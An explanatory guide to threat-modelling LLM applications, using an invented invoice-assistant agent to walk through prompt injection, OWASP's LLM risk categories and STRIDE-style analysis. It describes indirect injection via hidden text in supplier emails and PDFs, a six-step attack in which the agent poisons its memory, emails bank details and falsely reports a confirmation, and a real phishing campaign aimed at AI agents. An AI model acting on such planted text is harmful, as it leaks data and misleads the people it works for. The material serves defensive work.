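# Threat-Model Documents and Security Guides for Applications Built on Large Language Models

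## Threat models, LLM applications and prompt injection

A threat model is a statement of what a system must protect, from whom, under which assumptions, and what could go wrong. Security engineers have written threat models for ordinary software for decades, and teams that build on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too. A team can present the results in two documents. The threat-model record is a short document containing the team's threat model, its decisions, their owners and the tests. The security guide is for the deployer, the person or organisation that configures and runs the software and may not have built it. It covers how to run the software safely, what the software does not protect against, and what deployers must do themselves.

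Both documents must address a weakness that is unique to language models, or at least unusually hard to fix in them. An LLM receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish them.

### What an LLM application is

An LLM takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and shows, stores or acts on the reply. A company can train its own model, run one that somebody else trained, or call a provider's model over a network through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* separates these three cases because they raise different concerns. For example, a company that calls someone else's model discloses information with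 every call.

As an invented example, an invoice assistant reads the emails and PDF attachments that suppliers send to a company, looks up supplier records, and drafts and sends replies. It proposes payments for a clerk to approve and stores supplier preferences in memory, such as which address should receive receipts. It calls a provider's model over an API, so everything it sends to the model leaves the company.

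The context is all the text the model receives at one time. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write it in *SoK* as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the developer's system prompt, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is data. In the invoice assistant, $s$ holds the developer's standing instructions and $u$ might be the clerk's request to work through the morning's invoices. Everything else is $d$, including the emails, the text of the PDFs, the supplier records and the notes from memory. Some of this data comes from retrieval, in which the application searches a store of documents and copies what it finds into the context.

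The model can only produce text, so it cannot send an email by itself. Some of that text may be a request, in an agreed format, for the application to run a function, called a tool. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. An agent is an LLM application in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools in this way. The invoice assistant is an agent, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, while an agent that goes wrong leaks a record, deletes a row or moves money. They therefore consider injection against agents "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

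### Why instructions and data run together

Developers try to mark the difference with role tags, which label each stretch of text in a modern model's context as coming from the system, the user, a tool or another source. Vendors train models to give these sources different authority. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the developer's prompt ranks above the user's message, and tool outputs, retrieved documents and uploaded files have no authority at all. Under this scheme, the invoice assistant can use information from a supplier's email but should never follow instructions in it.

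The model has learned to follow the scheme as a habit, but nothing enforces it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measured how well the habit held by placing harmless questions in the data. In one test, the model must judge the sentiment of a paragraph of business news that ends by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question when it should only have judged the text around it. The separation score is based on the questions that the model answers when they appear in the instructions. It is the share of those questions that the model leaves unanswered when they appear in the data. On a set of 9,160 such items, no model they tested scored high. Careful prompting and fine-tuning (further training) either helped little or made the models less useful. The paper opens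 with an example similar to the invoice assistant, in which an email client was told only to summarise an email but sent a confirmation because the email asked for one, even though nobody was attempting an attack.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied more recent models. They trained a classifier to read, from a model's internal activations, which role tag surrounds a piece of text. The training data wrapped identical passages in every tag, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they ran it on a conversation, it identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% under tags that assigned the whole conversation to the user. The result depended on the text's style, and the tags had almost no effect. Across 1,000 attempts to make an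 agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Could better training remove the problem altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal machinery. Part of their proof asks how well any detector could tell, from one internal representation, whether it came from a trusted source. If both kinds of source are equally likely, the lowest achievable error is

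$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. At the input they plainly overlap, since the word "send" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, and a critic could press them there. The property they prove unattainable is also a demanding one: no change of encoding that preserves the meaning of untrusted text may alter the model's decisions about refusals, tools or memory. So the theorem rules out a guarantee. It gives no estimate of how often attacks work.

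The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 model, working as a browser agent, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but they were measured against particular attacks, and an attacker using email can make as many attempts as they like.

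Pant and colleagues name three kinds of design that their result does not cover: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which parts of the input can affect control decisions, and a policy engine outside the model that decides which actions to allow. In early work on the model itself, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data tokens different embeddings (input vectors) from instruction tokens. But a team that rents its model over an API cannot rebuild it, so it can use only the third design, the external policy engine.

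### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have met this kind of confusion before, most famously in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by inserting a visitor's web form input directly into a command. If the input is valid SQL, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the input, and the database determines the command's structure before the input is added. The database then treats the input only as a value, whatever it contains.

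Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, because in each case one channel carried both control and data. In the older cases, they write, "detection lost and structure won". The fix for SQL injection was structural and did not depend on better detection of malicious queries. It worked because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser distinguish commands from values. English has no such grammar. "Please confirm the new account number" can be an instruction or a piece of evidence depending on who wrote it and to whom, and the wording alone doesn't determine which it is.

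In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against relying on the comparison between the two. Its author, David C, explains that an LLM has no internal distinction between instructions and data, only a "next token". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions or mark the data in its prompt, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. The post instead compares an LLM to a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but the post calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", so its owners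 have to limit how likely the confusion is and how much damage it can do. An LLM may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Opus 5's results came later and do not really contradict this. They concern how likely prompt injection is to succeed, and the post accepts that progress is possible there. The post's design advice is about limiting damage, and it favours safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do. David C repeats a simple rule from an online discussion: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Taken literally, the rule would remove the invoice assistant's access to supplier lookup whenever it opened an email, which is most of its job. A team has to decide how far to follow the rule and record its decision.

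### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the instructions of its developer or user. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind. It showed that an attacker could plant text in a web page, a code repository or an email and wait for somebody else's application to read it. Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker was the user. The paper also showed that an injection copied into an application's memory could persist across sessions. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear when a clerk unknowingly pastes an injection from a supplier's website into the request box, because the user enters the text but does not intend an attack.

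For the invoice assistant, the indirect route matters most, because anyone who has the assistant's email address can use that route. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of this kind that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, contained fake invoices for around $88,000, forged reply chains and an expiring discount to hurry the reader. They also contained text, invisible to a person, for any AI agent that might be reading the mailbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda had also found phishing emails aimed at both people and AI agents. Injections appear on the open web too, where a scan of 1.2 billion addresses, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, found more than 12,000.

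A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content that the model would normally refuse to produce. Willison (2024) complained that people often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by what the attack overrides. An injection must override an instruction from the developer or user, however the attacker phrases the text. Persuading a model with no application built around it to explain how to make a weapon is therefore only a jailbreak. Getting the invoice assistant to email one supplier's bank details to another is only an injection, since safety training doesn't generally teach models to refuse to send bank details. Some attacks are both. The distinction matters to a team because the provider's safety training is aimed at jailbreaks, and the provider cannot know the rules of a particular customer's accounts department.

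### Threat modelling

A few more terms come from ordinary security practice. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft memo, distinguishes a threat (something undesirable that could happen to a system) from a vulnerability (the flaw that makes it possible) and an attack (someone exploiting the flaw). An asset is something that an attacker wants and that needs protection. The invoice assistant's assets include the company's money, the suppliers' bank details and the accuracy of its own memory. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees.

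"Threat model" has two uses that are easy to mix up. In research on attacks, it often means the assumptions about what the attacker controls, what they know and how many tries they get. Engineers use it more broadly for an account of the system, its threats and the responses to them. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, advises against modelling attackers, on the ground that too much characterisation biases the analysis. That advice is reasonable for a blog with a comment form but suits a prompt-injection defence less well, because, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the attacker it faces. A useful threat model for an LLM application needs both the assumptions about the attacker and the broader account of the system.

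The usual way to produce one is to ask four questions. Adam Shostack, a security consultant, introduced them in a book, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* gives them in nearly this form:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What will we do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

The first question calls for a description of the system and the second for a list of threats. MDN gives four possible answers to the third: eliminate the threat, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it and monitor it. The company could eliminate one route of attack by removing the assistant's ability to send replies, or reduce the threat by having the clerk read replies before they are sent. For the fourth question, AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*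 recommends turning the listed threats into test cases and revisiting the document when the system changes. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Quick Start Guide* says that anyone who asks the four questions is already threat modelling.

Many teams use STRIDE, the checklist from Kohnfelder and Garg's memo, to answer the second question. The wording below follows Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, which pairs each category with the property it threatens.

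| Category | What it means | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability |
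| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation |

The 1999 memo has no separate entry for prompt injection. Its closest entry, under elevation of privilege, is "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process", which is fairly similar. Newer lists name prompt injection explicitly, and OWASP, a security non-profit, ranks it first among its risks for LLM applications.

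### The invoice assistant's data flows

Teams commonly answer the first question by drawing a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five elements: processes, data stores, external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), the data flows between them, and trust boundaries. The diagrams date from the 1970s. Trust boundaries were added later, an addition that Shostack + Friends Blog considers critical. A table can hold the same information as a diagram.

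| From | To | What flows | Does it cross a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Assistant | Emails and PDF attachments | Yes. Anyone can write to the mailbox |
| Clerk | Assistant | Requests | No. The clerk is a signed-in employee |
| Supplier records | Assistant | Contacts and bank details | No. The company maintains the records |
| Assistant | Provider's model | The whole context | Yes. The text leaves the company |
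| Provider's model | Assistant | Replies and requests for tool calls | Yes. Anything in the context may have shaped them |
| Assistant | Supplier | Email replies | Yes. The text leaves the company |
| Assistant | Clerk | Proposed payments | Yes. A proposal may rest on a supplier's text |
| Clerk | Payment system | Approved payments | No. Only the clerk can release money |
| Assistant | Memory | Notes on supplier preferences | Yes. The notes derive from suppliers' emails |
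| Memory | Assistant | The same notes, on later days | Yes, for the same reason |

A conventional diagram would probably miss the boundary around the assistant's memory, since the memory is stored on the company's own servers and only the assistant writes to it. But a note the assistant made from a supplier's email on Monday can return to its context on Thursday. Unless the application has recorded where the note came from, nothing distinguishes it from a decision the company made.

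## The OWASP risk categories for LLM applications

The invoice assistant's data flow table shows where text crosses a trust boundary, but not what could go wrong there. To work that out, many teams start with a list of common failures from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP publishes free guidance on software security and is best known for its top ten list of web application risks. Its publications have no legal force, but according to the testing company Respan (2026), auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline.

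OWASP published the first list for LLM applications in 2023. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. Wilson says the early assumption that careful developers could largely avoid prompt injection, as they can SQL injection, proved false. The second edition came out in November 2024 as the 2025 list, and OWASP (2026) dates the third to 3 August 2026. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the document grew from 46 pages to 122 between those two editions.

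### The ten categories

OWASP defines prompt injection (LLM01 in its numbering) as any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the input can come from a legitimate user as well as an attacker. The 2026 edition adds instructions hidden in images and audio. In the invoice assistant, text hidden from the clerk in a supplier's PDF could lead the model to propose paying the wrong account. OWASP's advice, which resembles the NCSC's, is to assume that the model will sometimes follow such text and to limit what it can do and where its output can go.

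HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, reports that OWASP also recommends Willison's check, under which an agent is in danger if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The invoice assistant does all three. The guide claims that removing any one of them closes the high-impact route. This is reasonable for data theft, but an assistant that could not send email could still present a false payment to the clerk.

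Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) happens when confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel. Besides the model's reply, Respan's account of the entry lists the arguments of tool calls, logs, embeddings and even the timing of responses as possible channels. The invoice assistant, for example, might write suppliers' bank details to a log that an outside contractor can read. Users may enter confidential data that later surfaces elsewhere, or a search may cover a shared drive that holds more than it should. Models can also reveal their training data. HackerDNA cites an attack from November 2023 that extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200. OWASP advises applying the same classification and redaction rules to every channel as to the reply.

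Excessive agency (LLM03) means that an application can do more than its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The malfunction could come from an injection or an ordinary mistake. The root causes are excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. For example, the invoice assistant's email tool might also delete messages, its supplier lookup might use a database account that can change bank details, and its replies might go out without anyone reading them. The remedies Citadelo lists are to remove unnecessary tools and functions, run each tool with the requesting user's permissions, and have a person approve high-impact actions.

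Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but permission to edit suppliers' bank details seems unlikely to help the invoice assistant repair any.

Supply chain (LLM04) covers the parts a team gets from others, such as models, training data, software packages and adapters (small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour). An attacker can tamper with or replace a part, and some model file formats run code as soon as a program loads them. HackerDNA describes "slopsquatting", in which attackers register package names that coding assistants tend to invent and then wait for developers to install them. A developer who wants the invoice assistant to read PDFs could install such a package. The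 main controls are digital signatures and file hashes, because documentation alone doesn't prove where a part came from. A team that rents its model cannot check the model's files and has to rely on the provider.

Data and model poisoning (LLM05) means corrupting data or a model so that the harmful behaviour is already present when the application runs. It can happen during training or wherever an application takes in, retrieves or reuses data. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so routine tests can miss the problem. A false supplier preference in the invoice assistant's memory would count as poisoned data. Validating data before the system absorbs it takes much less work than repairing the damage later, which, according to HackerDNA, can mean checking all the data again, retraining the model or replacing it.

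Unbounded consumption (LLM06) is excessive and uncontrolled use of the model. It can make a service unavailable, run up an unsustainable bill or let someone copy the model by querying it repeatedly. An attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost, and an agent multiplies the effect because one request may start dozens of operations. Someone could send the invoice assistant a single email with several hundred long attachments, and the company would pay for it to read them all. Limiting the number of requests would not help much against one email. OWASP therefore calls for hard spending caps, controls that count tokens and automatic cut-offs for agents stuck in loops.

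Misinformation (LLM07) is false, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent. It can occur without an attacker because models make things up, and ambiguous prompts and biased data contribute. The assistant might tell the clerk that an account number matches the supplier record without looking up the record. OWASP recommends grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and separating generation from execution, so that something checks a claim before anyone acts on it. Ordinary code can check an account number by comparing it with the one in the supplier record.

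Hidden context exposure (LLM08) occurs when an outsider extracts or reconstructs material that the application gives the model but does not intend users to see, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and workflow rules. Suppose the invoice assistant's system prompt contains a rule that only invoices above €5,000 need a second check. A supplier who learned this rule from the assistant's replies could keep every false invoice below the limit. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover the context, keeping passwords and other secrets out of it, and never relying on it as the only control over who may do what.

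Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) concern applications that search by similarity, converting each passage of text into a vector and retrieving the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. An attacker can craft a passage so that it ranks highly, or reconstruct text from its vector. Many of these attacks work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. If several subsidiaries shared one index for the assistant's memory, a search on behalf of one could return another's notes. Even if the application filtered those notes out afterwards, the number of results or the time taken might reveal that they existed. The search itself should therefore cover only what the requester may see. Ordinary access flaws add to the risk, and HackerDNA notes that OWASP cites two, in Milvus and RAGFlow, with severity scores of 9.3 out of 10.

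Improper output handling (LLM10) means passing the model's output to another component without enough validation. If the clerk's review screen displays the assistant's summary as a web page, an image link in the summary could make the browser send supplier data to an attacker's server as part of the image's address. Developers can fix this with familiar methods, by treating the output as untrusted input and encoding it for its destination. Parameterised queries do work here when the output goes to a database.

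### One attack in six categories

The categories are less distinct in practice. Suppose an attacker posing as a real supplier writes to the invoice assistant and attaches a document containing text aimed at the model.

1. The assistant follows the text, which is prompt injection.
2. It saves a false note that the supplier's correspondence should go to a new address. The assistant's memory now contains poisoned data.
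3. Days later, the clerk asks about the supplier, and a similarity search ranks the false note first because the attacker worded it to match such requests. This is a vector and embedding weakness.
4. The assistant emails the supplier's bank details to the new address, which is sensitive information disclosure.
5. It could do so only because nobody had to approve the email, which is excessive agency.
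6. It tells the clerk that the supplier has confirmed the change. That is misinformation.

IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026) announces a briefing for engineers on the 2025 list and mentions a similar case study, in which one poisoned document involves six of the list's risk categories.

A team would probably do better to record this as one threat with several labels, since prompt injection describes how the attack began, excessive agency describes a design weakness, and disclosure describes the result. Recording six separate threats will overstate the team's problems. A team that records only a prompt injection may overlook the easiest place to intervene, which is to require the clerk's approval for any email containing bank details. This would stop the disclosure, whatever had caused the assistant to draft the email.

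### How OWASP ranked them

Earlier editions ranked the risks by practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, Wilson told ReversingLabs, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. OWASP's announcement mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents", but other accounts of the document give the same figures.

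The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders reasoned that a single noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. At this weight, the data can move a category when it differs widely from the vote, but it can't reorder the whole list.

The weights leave open what exactly OWASP combined. The simplest method would be to average each category's rank in the vote, $v$, with its rank in the incident data, $d$:

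$$\text{score} = 0.75\,v + 0.25\,d.$$

Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten in the data, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and the data. If it came second in both, its average would be 2, which would put it first overall. It finished second, so OWASP cannot have simply averaged the ranks. OWASP may have used scores in which a large lead in the vote outweighs a low rank in the data. Either way, prompt injection came first because of the vote.

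### Where the vote and the incidents disagree

The project leaders attribute prompt injection's low incident count to what they call a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes their explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates a risk that mature teams spend heavily to contain.

This explanation is plausible, and falling attack success rates such as Opus 5's are consistent with it. But sensitive information disclosure ranks high on both measures even though companies have also worked hard to prevent data leaks, so effort alone doesn't keep a category out of the incident data. Other statements from OWASP are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's guidance says there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques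 are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, many injections should succeed. They might do no harm where teams have limited what the model can do, but the incident data also supports a high rank for excessive agency, which suggests that many teams haven't set such limits.

The sources of the data could explain much of the gap. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published products. An attack on one company's in-house invoice assistant would not normally produce an entry, and the company would have reasons to keep quiet about it. A database of AI harms depends on someone noticing the harm and identifying AI as a cause, and people are more likely to miss text hidden in a PDF than a confidently wrong answer in plain view.

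Classification could also hide injections. If a report describes only an assistant emailing bank details to a stranger, a classifier will reasonably file the incident under disclosure, even if an injection caused it. The incidents with too little detail to classify may include more hidden injections, because establishing the cause takes an investigation.

Successful prompt injections may also be rarer than practitioners believe. Criminals can still deceive the clerk directly, and agents with access to anything valuable are fairly new. The phishing campaign that Sublime Security observed in October shows that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed. OWASP could test the defence effect by comparing companies with strong and weak defences that face similar numbers of attempts. If defences explain the low count, the weakly defended companies should have many more incidents, which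 a total count cannot show. Gaps in reporting and classification would lower the count even if nobody defended anything, so the low count is poor evidence that defences are working or that successful injections are rare.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, argues that many teams still judge the risk by the past use of LLMs as chatbots rather than agents. This concern applies to the invoice assistant because its proposals lead to payments.

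However, a frequent failure can carry less risk than a rare one. The assistant might misread an invoice every week and waste a few minutes of the clerk's time, while one successful injection in five years might cost $88,000. Voters may also have ranked misinformation low because they work in security and think first of attackers. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm. A team needs to consider both, along with the damage each failure would do in its own system.

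### Why old category numbers mislead

Eight of the ten categories changed position between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The table uses Respan's mapping, with the current names.

| Category | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| Excessive agency | LLM03 | LLM06 | LLM08 |
| Supply chain | LLM04 | LLM03 | LLM05 |
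| Data and model poisoning | LLM05 | LLM04 | LLM03 |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM06 | LLM10 | LLM04 |
| Misinformation | LLM07 | LLM09 | LLM09 |
| Hidden context exposure | LLM08 | LLM07 | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM09 | LLM08 | None |
| Improper output handling | LLM10 | LLM05 | LLM02 |

LLM06 has meant something different in every edition. Suppose a company's 2025 contract with a software supplier requires an annual test for "LLM06". The parties meant excessive agency, but a tester who uses the current list will test for unbounded consumption and may report that the supplier has met the requirement. Old tickets and incident reviews can be misread in the same way. Claw Times reports that OWASP's own review of incidents from early 2026 filed a breach of Mexican government agencies under LLM06, meaning excessive agency. Writing the year and category name with the number,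 as in "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency", avoids the confusion.

The category names can mislead because their scope has changed between versions of the list. Hidden context exposure was called "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and covered less. The 2023 list had separate categories for model theft and insecure plugin design. Model theft is now part of unbounded consumption, and OWASP split insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain.

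A change in rank is weak evidence of whether a risk has grown. Patel told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell five places because the risks above it had become more urgent, even though its scope had increased. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the new use of incident data also raised misinformation and unbounded consumption above where the vote alone would have put them. Both might have ranked as high in 2025 if OWASP had used incident data then.

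### The list for agentic applications

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the list's first edition to 9 December 2025. The list has its own identifiers, ASI01 to ASI10, and covers risks such as goal hijacking (redirecting an agent towards an attacker's aim), tool misuse, privilege abuse, poisoned memory and rogue agents.

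OWASP intends the LLM list to cover a model that is a component of an application, and the agentic list to cover a model that acts, with tools, a memory and effects on other systems. The invoice assistant therefore falls under the agentic list. But the lists overlap, since excessive agency, third on the LLM list, is largely about what a model can do with tools. Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists and that OWASP advises reading both. For the invoice assistant's team, the agentic list is most useful for assessing the memory and the chain of tool calls, while the LLM list remains useful for assessing the model provider, the software packages and the clerk's review screen.

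### What a ranked list can do

The list gives developers, auditors and customers a shared vocabulary for risks such as "excessive agency". An appendix maps the categories to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The list is also a good check for omissions. Respan suggests going through the categories and naming the feature of the application that makes each one possible. For the invoice assistant, the mailbox makes prompt injection possible and the review screen makes improper output handling possible. If a category has no matching feature, it may be irrelevant, or the team may have forgotten part of the system. A team that had left the memory out of its data flow diagram would have a good chance of noticing when it reached data poisoning.

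But the list cannot describe a particular system. The damage a false proposal from the invoice assistant could do depends on details such as whether a clerk must approve each payment, and whether that clerk approves two hundred on a busy Friday. The ranking draws on practitioners' opinions and incidents across many kinds of software, so a team should not copy its order into a list of priorities. For an assistant that handles payments, misinformation may deserve a place near the top. Vector and embedding weaknesses don't apply if the assistant finds its notes by supplier number.

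The incident data is also limited evidence for OWASP's advice. The project leaders write, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders believe they can now support this approach with evidence. The incidents can show which failures are common, but showing that the approach works would require comparing systems that use it with systems that don't.

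Some threats to the company are on neither list. For example, a criminal can send a fake invoice with no hidden text. The assistant summarises it correctly, the clerk approves it, and the company loses the money. A team will find that threat only by looking at how the company pays its suppliers.

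## Ways of finding threats, and how well they work

Several aids help a team work out what can go wrong in its own system. Lists of threat categories such as STRIDE help a person move from a general threat to a specific one. Catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS describe attacks that people have already carried out or demonstrated. Some software tools generate a list of threats from a data flow diagram. These aids vary widely in the effort they take, and the evidence on how well they work comes from a handful of small studies.

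### STRIDE in practice

Analysts usually apply STRIDE either per element or per interaction. In the per-element method, they go through the elements of the diagram and consider the threat categories that a standard chart assigns to each type. In the per-interaction method, they go through the exchanges between elements instead. The chart assigns spoofing and repudiation to external entities, so a team reviewing the invoice assistant would consider whether somebody could pose as a supplier, and whether a supplier could later deny having asked for a change of bank details. Both questions are worth asking, but neither leads the team to consider that text in a PDF could make the model propose a false payment. The team could find that threat under elevation of privilege when it reviews the assistant itself, if it already knows that models sometimes follow instructions in their data.

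*TRACE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, lists STRIDE's well-known weaknesses. STRIDE produces too many threats on any sizeable diagram, depends on the quality of the diagram and does not rank risks. Its categories also do not show who the actor is or whether the action was authorised. This matters for a confused deputy, such as an assistant that emails bank details to the wrong address, because the assistant is allowed to read the details and to use the email tool.

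In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, use STRIDE to analyse a home monitoring system. In about two hours, the average team found between five and six correct threats and roughly ten incorrect ones. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.40 for teams applying STRIDE per element and 0.43 for teams applying it per interaction. One team reported 70 threats, of which 7 were correct. The students strongly agreed that the work was tedious.

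The original experiment had 110 students, larger teams and about twice the time. Its teams averaged 14.3 correct threats with the per-element method and 11.6 with the per-interaction method, with precision around 0.6. In both experiments, students found fewer threats under repudiation and elevation of privilege than under the other categories. This is a concern for LLM applications because prompt injection fits best under elevation of privilege.

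Professionals have trouble too. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied two automotive industry teams analysing a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. A team of three used STRIDE per element and ranked the threats at the end. A team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look for threats to those. Each team had up to six hours.

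| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too little detail to assess | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The 15 threats that the researchers could not assess included neither a realistic attack scenario nor a vulnerability. One entry included the sentence "The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team recorded the same threat and described what an attacker could collect and use. It also found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats, plus four that the STRIDE team missed.

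The paper gives both teams a precision of 1 because it leaves the 15 unassessable threats out of the calculation. Counting them as errors would give the STRIDE team 12/27, or 0.44, which is close to the students' result. Mbaka and Tuma did count threats without a description as errors, so the professionals' apparent advantage in precision may be largely due to the difference in scoring.

Only one team used each method, so differences between the people could explain the result. Thirteen of the 15 vague threats were also low priority, so the vagueness harmed the STRIDE team's results less than the count suggests. Still, the invoice assistant's team could, with little effort, start from the company's money, the suppliers' bank details and the accuracy of the memory, and follow each through the diagram. It should also write down how each threat would happen, because "the assistant can be manipulated"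 is no more useful than "the phone can be hacked".

Neither automotive team could know whether it had found every threat. Threat analysis has no definition of done and no guarantee of completeness, as Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. Practitioners therefore spend time rechecking their material to confirm that the threats are feasible and that they have not missed an important one.

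### PHANTOM-B

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers a counterpart to STRIDE for the parts of a system that call an LLM, whether the company runs the model itself or rents it. The name is an acronym for eight threats. The questions below paraphrase those in the paper.

| Threat | What the team asks |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone inject a prompt? |
| Hallucination | What if the model makes things up more often than we hope? |
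| Anthropomorphisation | Are we treating the model as if it were a person? |
| Non-explainability | When must we explain an output, and to whom? |
| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or on purpose? |
| Over-reliance | What does the model decide or control, and does that expose us to more attacks? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we done the ordinary security work, including control of the data the model can reach? |
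| Biases | Which biases does the model have, and can we accept them here? |

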